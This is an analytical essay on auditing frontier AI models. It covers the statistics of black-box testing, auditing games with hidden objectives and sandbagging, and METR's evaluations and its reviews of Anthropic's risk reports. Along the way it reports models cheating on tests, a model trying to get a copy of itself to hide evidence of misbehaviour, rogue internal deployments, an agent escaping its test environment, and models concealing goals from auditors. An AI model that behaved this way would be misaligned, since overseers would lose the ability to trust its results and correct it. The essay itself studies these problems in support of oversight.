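Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to one query in 10,000, at random. The chance that an auditor sees none in m queries is (1 − 1/10,000)ᵐ, which shrinks slowly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of queries the auditor needs as:

m = ln(1/η) / ε

Here ε is the rate of the behaviour, and η is the highest acceptable chance that the auditor misses it. For a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous advice at least once, η is 0.05 and the auditor needs ln(20) / 0.0001, or about 30,000 queries. An auditor who stopped at 10,000 would have a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. If the public sent ten million queries a day, the chatbot would give dangerous advice about 1,000 times a day.

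A program can easily send 30,000 queries, but someone has to judge the answers. If the judge recognises only half of the dangerous ones, the auditor needs 60,000 queries.

The calculation also assumes that the behaviour is as common in the test as in real use. Suppose it depends on an unknown trigger that appears in one test query in a million but in a tenth of real conversations. With 30,000 queries, the auditor has a 3% chance of hitting the trigger, and would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance. Srivastava proves that if triggers are scattered without any pattern, an auditor gains nothing by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

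That is the worst case, but real triggers often have a pattern that a person might guess. An auditor who thought of changing the year would have needed only a handful of queries to find the trigger in the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024.

With white-box access, an auditor can use a probe, a classifier that detects from a model's internal activity whether a trigger is active. In Srivastava's analysis, the number of examples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy rather than on how rarely the trigger appears in tests, but some of the examples have to come from real use. If the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not a trigger is active, about 62,000 examples from real use and as many from tests are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Someone also has to build the probe and measure its accuracy, which is hard if nobody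 has seen the trigger at work.

### What deeper access lets an auditor do

Casper and colleagues argue for more access by going through audit methods one at a time. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and can use this to search efficiently for attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An auditor without the weights has to estimate the same effects from many queries, or develop an attack on an open model and hope that it works on the closed one too. Access to the weights also lets an auditor alter the model's internal activity directly. This partly addresses the problem of unknown triggers, because it can reveal a failure even when nobody knows which input would cause it.

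Examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect examples of this, but no number of good answers rules it out. If a classifier could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. It would not be proof, because the classifier might be poor.

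Another method is fine-tuning, or training the model further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge often remains, and a small number of new examples can undo most of that safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out what it could do if someone stole the weights, or if the company let customers train it.

Outside-the-box access mostly helps auditors decide where to look. Engineers may spend weeks finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor who gets their code does not have to repeat that work. An auditor can also see from internal test results what the company has already tested. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. An auditor can also trace a fault to a decision, such as hiring an unrepresentative group of people to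 label the data.

Giving auditors more access creates more ways for secrets to leak. Casper and colleagues propose that the company run the auditor's white-box tools on its own servers and return only the results, so that the weights never leave. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model. For unrestricted access, they could work in secure rooms on company premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Some AI evaluators have since begun to do this. Non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would work much as they do in financial auditing. The paper argues that a company's own researchers may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. It also concedes that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and fully secure. Some results that look harmless could let an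 auditor reconstruct the weights.

This shows that auditors with more access can do more. Whether they find more faults is a separate question, and it needs an experiment.

### Four teams and a model with a hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran such an experiment for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to keep its goal secret. The model ended up doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things nobody had trained it to do, such as recommending bottled water too often.

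Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Marks also worked on, reports that the first three teams found the hidden goal and the fourth did not. The successful teams' methods included interpretability tools, probing the model's behaviour and searching the training data.

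Limited access could plausibly have caused the failure. A fondness for bottled water looks like an isolated quirk, and the model would not explain it. A team that could search the training data might find a document saying that reward models favor bottled water, and from there find the other flaws. The fourth team had to guess the connection from the quirks alone.

But the experiment had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the query-only team. The teams may also have differed in skill. And the researchers had planted the goal partly through documents, which made the training data unusually revealing. A fault that develops by accident may have no document describing it. The experiment shows that auditors with deep access can uncover a concealed goal, but it is only weak evidence that they need that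 access.

Human auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gets around this by giving the game to AI agents, which can start afresh repeatedly. A single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the goal, which supports the obvious reading of the original result. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

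### Later tests give a mixed answer

Sheshadri and colleagues tested access on many more models. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses described the behaviour.

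| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat plus summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat plus the worst white-box tool | 22.3% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, then sent them to the target as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This is still black-box access, but it requires more control over the input than a chat window gives. White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 percentage points.

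One reason is that the investigator used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered one useful tool, the investigator did not try it. In another case, the target's hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems, and a white-box tool pointed to features related to programming competitions. The investigator asked some general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The white-box tool that did worst often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

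These results count against the idea that white-box access automatically makes an audit better. They are weaker evidence on whether it would help a capable human team, since the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. The study compared black-box with white-box access but did not test outside-the-box access, because the tools did not include a search of the training data, which had mattered so much in the earlier game.

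Auditors with deep access can fail too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners had to identify models that deliberately hid their abilities during tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A rival team had prepared five models to fool them. Using queries and some white-box methods, the auditors classified one model correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training reliably brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so it worked better for countering sandbagging than for detecting it.

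Coin flips would get at most one of the five right about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the auditors did worse than guessing. But they clearly did not have a reliable method. The result is most relevant to cases where the developer is dishonest, because the rival team built its models to deceive.

The most encouraging result comes from an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. Using the auditor's reports and transcripts, a researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's summary alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged incriminating transcripts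 from the other two, but averaging scores over thousands of transcripts obscured that evidence.

This audit relied on behaviour and used no white-box methods. But the auditor knew to look for sabotage and did the audit at Anthropic, and so had background that an outsider might lack. An outside auditor may need some outside-the-box access just to know what to look for.

More information does not always help an auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors extra material before the auditors tested whether coding models would cheat on impossible tasks. Transcripts of the target's earlier tests raised the cheating scores in all four combinations of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditors got only a paragraph describing the earlier test. Giving auditors a real codebase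 for inspiration lowered the scores in two of the four combinations, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on two other behaviours. Because the scores changed while the target model stayed the same, a single score is a poor guide to how often that model cheats.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* proposes black-box access as the minimum, with more only where the audit requires it. Documents and data are weaker evidence than querying the finished model, because developers can train very different models on the same data. Querying the model is like crash-testing a car. It does not reveal the design or anyone's personal data, and an auditor can run the same test on every company's model, even after a company changes its methods. This makes it practical to set a common standard and repeat the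 audit often.

In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* does not go as far as Google, and accepts that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, the formula for Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned it early on.

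To decide how much more access an auditor needs, the paper treats an audit as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical method for choosing between two claims. The auditor starts with a null hypothesis, for example that the model complies with a rule, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor then gathers evidence and applies a decision rule fixed in advance. The false positive rate is the chance of failing a model that complies, and the true positive rate is the chance of failing one that does not.

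Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to give harmful answers to at most 1% of queries. An auditor sends 1,000 queries and fails the chatbot if it gives 16 or more harmful answers. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the auditor wrongly fails it about 5% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, the auditor correctly fails it about 84% of the time, but only about 43% of the time if the rate is 1.5%. Sending 5,000 queries, with the threshold adjusted to match, would raise the chance of failing a chatbot with a 1.5% rate to about 93%.

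The null hypothesis determines which side has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the chatbot breaks the rule, the company has to show that it does not. For a chatbot at the 1% limit to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the auditor could accept at most four harmful answers.

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Auditor presumes compliance | Auditor presumes a violation |
|---|---|---|
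| 0 to 4 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 to 15 | Pass | Fail |
| 16 or more | Fail | Fail |

The presumption also affects how much a company wants to disclose. If the auditor presumes compliance, the company does best by disclosing little, since weak evidence leaves the presumption in place. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has a reason to provide data, documents or deeper access. New York's hiring rules require enough data for a statistically significant audit but do not specify the null hypothesis. A test can produce significant evidence against a null hypothesis but cannot confirm one, so an employer with a fair tool might never reach significance if the auditor presumes the tool is fair.

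An auditor is justified in asking for more access when no practical number of queries would make both error rates acceptable. Black-box access is probably enough to check the selection rates in New York, because the law is about outcomes, which an auditor can estimate by sampling. It is less likely to be enough to check whether a company has complied with a rule to delete someone's data from its model. If a rule allowed one harmful answer in a million, an auditor would need about 3 million queries without a single harmful answer to show compliance at the same confidence.

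The framework has two weak points. First, auditors usually test for many things, and an auditor who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of wrongly failing a fully compliant model on at least one. Second, the error rates depend on assumptions, such as that the test queries resemble real ones. A hidden trigger breaks that assumption without showing up in the results, so the auditor would calculate low error rates and see no reason to ask for the weights. I therefore think auditors of the most capable models should get some white-box and outside-the-box access from the start, while black-box access is a reasonable default for a tool that ranks job applicants.

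### Three answers from one evaluation

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with much more than black-box access. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), and answered questions about its internal practices. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free access and computing credits from companies.

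METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

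| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. More access would not obviously have helped, because the problem was in the test. If a model cheats on a task, an auditor can find out exactly how it cheated and still not know whether it could have done the task honestly. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the auditor leaves those tasks out. If the pass mark is 50%, the model fails under the first rule and passes under the other two.

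There were also too few hard tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. If a few of those have to be thrown out because the model cheated, there is almost nothing left to base an estimate on.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This judgement is reasonable but less independent than a measurement of METR's own.

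The deeper access was more useful for judging the model's conduct. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt faults, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse ones. But if a later model shows fewer faults, it may have improved or learned to evade monitoring. METR says that an evaluation before release cannot determine which, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

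OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says they were checking for confidential information and that their review did not change any of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

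Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had set out what such reports should contain, subject to security and confidentiality:

1. The claim: whether the evaluation compares systems, estimates the limit of a model's abilities or tests safeguards.
2. The content: enough about the tasks for readers to understand what they measure.
3. The tested system: the model, its settings, its tools, its safeguards and its harness, which is the software that lets it carry out a task.
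4. The budget: how many attempts the model had, and how much time, text and money it used.
5. The elicitation methods: how the evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance.
6. The validity checks: how they looked for anything that could distort the result, and what they did about it.

A model's test score can depend heavily on how many tokens (short pieces of text) it is allowed to use. In a test of cyberattack skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A report that gave only the score at 10 million would have understated what a well-funded attacker could do.

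To ensure that results are valid, OpenAI tells evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, tasks whose answers the model may already have seen, broken tasks and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). It cites METR's evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR excluded successes that came from cheating. Apollo Research found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.5's answers. But in 52% of the samples from that test, the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, a reason for caution that an auditor who saw only the answers would have missed.

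METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does well on the sixth item of OpenAI's list, because it gives all three estimates and explains the choice behind each. The list does not ask evaluators to disclose what access they had, who paid them or whether the company could edit the report, but METR volunteered all of this. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that readers cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access. Readers also need some assurance that the auditor tested the same model the company serves to customers. For now, they mostly have to take this on trust.

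## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR tests models, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and since 2025 it has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports with its evidence that its Claude models pose a stated level of risk, such as "very low". METR reads the unredacted reports and publishes its own judgement of the reasoning.

According to the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

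### How a review works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure, most of which METR used again in early 2026:

1. Anthropic staff draft the risk report and mark the passages they want to keep from the public.
2. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which is separate from the report's authors, writes an internal review.
3. METR receives the unredacted report, the proposed redactions and a draft of the internal review.
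4. METR asks for more evidence, in writing or in conversation with staff.
5. Anthropic revises the report, and METR revises its review to match.
6. Anthropic checks METR's review for confidential information before METR publishes it.

METR rates each main claim on adequacy of information and analytical rigour. Information is inadequate if Anthropic explains its evidence unclearly or leaves out something it could easily have supplied. For example, Anthropic said that some kinds of sabotage would take complex actions but did not explain how it knew. Rigour depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks partly because malicious prompts could easily trick it, and METR replied that this was barely evidence of such unreliability.

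METR then states separately whether it agrees with the claim, since a claim can be true even if the argument for it is poor. It grades each issue as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the report's conclusion, while a critical one probably would. METR recorded no critical issues in its first three reviews.

When METR reviews redactions, it asks how much Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether the redacted text matters to any disagreement. In the pilot, METR found the redactions justified but asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted passage, about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in capability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic now discloses in the public version that it gave METR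 an estimate of the increase in effective computing power. METR could not verify the estimate.

### The pilot report

The pilot report, published in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It gave three general reasons for thinking the risk from Opus 4 was very low: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

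METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident in its argument about hidden reasoning. Anthropic assumed that a model with bad intentions would have to work out its plans in its chain of thought, where monitors could read them. METR thought the model might do simpler things, such as recognising a test, without writing anything down. This would be more likely if training had penalised the model for writing down bad reasoning, because the model might then learn to behave the same way without writing the reasoning down.

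METR therefore asked how much of this pressure there had been. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR exposed the mistake by asking a follow-up question, which did not require access to the training runs.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's risk report. The final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, a few of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by rewriting the report, which improved its argument, but most of the changes were to the text rather than the model. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models.

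METR had less success checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic called for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the answers. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was misleading and would say so, one interview would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and ten interviews would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

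### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and Anthropic had not analysed this in depth. METR also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. In its own tests, METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had checked the two models differently.

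METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In one answer, Anthropic said that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The answer made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that the other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

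Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier review, which covers the report as METR first received it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism.

The report's evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was thin. To rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, and Anthropic followed up with those five. METR criticised the follow-up in March, but wrote that all five had changed their answers after it.

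Anthropic also used the survey in the automated research section of its February 2026 Risk Report, which METR reviewed that spring. This time METR saw the survey questions and more details of the follow-up, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR (2026) recorded the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, published in May, but removed it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

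The survey's design matters more than one answer out of 16, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises that design in detail. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as people who thought it was 0.1%. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which hinted at the expected answer. Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, so any corrections could only make the model look less capable.

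METR also doubted that staff could judge the effect of AI on their own work. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Even a perfect survey would not have settled the question, because Anthropic had asked only about full automation. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran every experiment while people still chose the direction of research.

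METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available before a model's release, or for a model that the company uses only internally, so the same review carried out before release might well have ended in disagreement.

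### The speed-up that was "not yet" double

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026, covering February to July. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which provides little independent scrutiny because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

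METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR had much more information for the section on automated research, because Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data with it for a broader study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

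The disagreement was about an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company had updated the threshold since its previous report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one way to meet it. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

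In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the unredacted text was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

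At that pace, 12 months of work would bring 23.6 months of progress at the old rate, about 11 days short of the threshold. If the estimate were too low by 1.5%, the true figure would be 2. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate about its central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate if the factor had been 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and its argument is the stronger one, because a company that is 11 days short may need to prepare its safeguards immediately, while one at 1.2 may have time.

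The 1.97 does not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the policy also requires AI to have caused much of the acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, although it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold but posed a low catastrophic risk. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

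Five days later, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold leads to closer monitoring. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Anthropic also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

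METR found the difference between the public and private wording by reading both versions. No amount of querying the model would have revealed it. METR's right to describe the difference was as important as its access to both versions.

### Four companies in one report

A review of a company's report begins with the risks and evidence that the company chose to include. METR also wanted to make its own assessment of the risks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into assessments of the industry. One reason is that a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

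METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was the first attempt. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR ran its own tests, wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

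METR organised the evidence by whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to act against their developers. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until they approved the release of their information, they could withdraw without anyone outside learning of it. Four companies appear in the report, and a reader cannot tell whether any others started the process and withdrew. The companies could also withhold or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

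METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the result. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

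### Money, access and friends

METR works unpaid, so it has no fee to lose by criticising a company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that give METR free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If one of these companies stopped cooperating, METR would therefore lose more than the chance to review a risk report. METR can test public models without their developers' help, as it has done with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it needs a developer's cooperation to read an unredacted risk report.

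The people involved also come from the same small field. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. A few METR staff had given informal comments on early drafts of the pilot report before they or their colleagues formally reviewed it. Familiarity probably helps reviewers get candid answers, but it can also make them too ready to believe what they are told.

The companies' power over publication has varied:

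| Publication | What companies could do beforehand | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Anthropic could review it under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto it | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated-research review, May 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto it | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company could withhold its own information or leave silently | METR removed some supporting details |
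| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto it | Minor edits after feedback, no redactions |
| Automated-research review, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR describes the redactions that mattered |

In New York, employers with poor bias audits could keep them private, so the published audits probably gave too favorable a picture. Letting a company veto publication of a review creates the same problem, and METR has said it wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not block them. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the two reports from early 2026, so readers would at least have noticed if a review had never appeared.

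METR has less control over the wording in some of its work. For its September assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but METR also ran a few tests of its own.

### What a dishonest developer could do

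Reviewing an argument takes few resources. METR needed about ten weeks for the pilot and one month for the Opus 4.6 report, and it could find a badly designed survey or an unsupported step without running any tests. An outside reader who does not share Anthropic's assumptions is well placed to find such faults, though internal reviewers are more likely to know which experiments went wrong.

But METR has acknowledged that the early process would not withstand a developer that tried to game it. Anthropic selected most of the evidence, and if a developer left out an unwelcome test result, METR might learn of it only from an employee. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the pilot report, but the answer came from Anthropic, which said it had received no reports of non-compliance with its policy related to sabotage. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no power to demand the underlying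 files and has to ask for them.

METR's best findings came from reviewing Anthropic, which answered its questions even when the answers were embarrassing. These findings are good evidence that outside review can correct an honest company's mistakes, but they provide little evidence about how it would work on a company that wanted to hide something.

Reviewers also have no agreed standard to apply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. For example, METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its view that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without a limit fixed in advance, Anthropic could treat each new incident as too minor to change the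 rating. METR has asked Anthropic for predictions that could turn out wrong, such as which long tasks a model will fail to complete.

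## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR wrote its early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from outside the company, using the documents and answers Anthropic gave it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and use some of their internal systems. These embedded evaluators still work for their own organisations, and most of them plan to publish what they find.

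### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough:

1. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks may arise then. For example, a model might start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor.
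2. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. No test of the model can reveal whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it, or what staff do after an alarm.
3. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

Apollo cites the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face as an example. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage risk.

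OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities such as deception and cyberattacks. Those tests measured what the model could do but did not examine how training had shaped it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for. An evaluator who saw only the last version could not tell when this began or which tasks had caused it.

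In two earlier short exercises, outsiders with access to internal systems found faults in the companies' monitoring that nobody could have found by querying a finished model. METR reported in its *Updates* in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities.

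### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every company building the most capable models give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down together, and called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to do so. Anthropic would start giving evaluators this access without waiting for the other companies.

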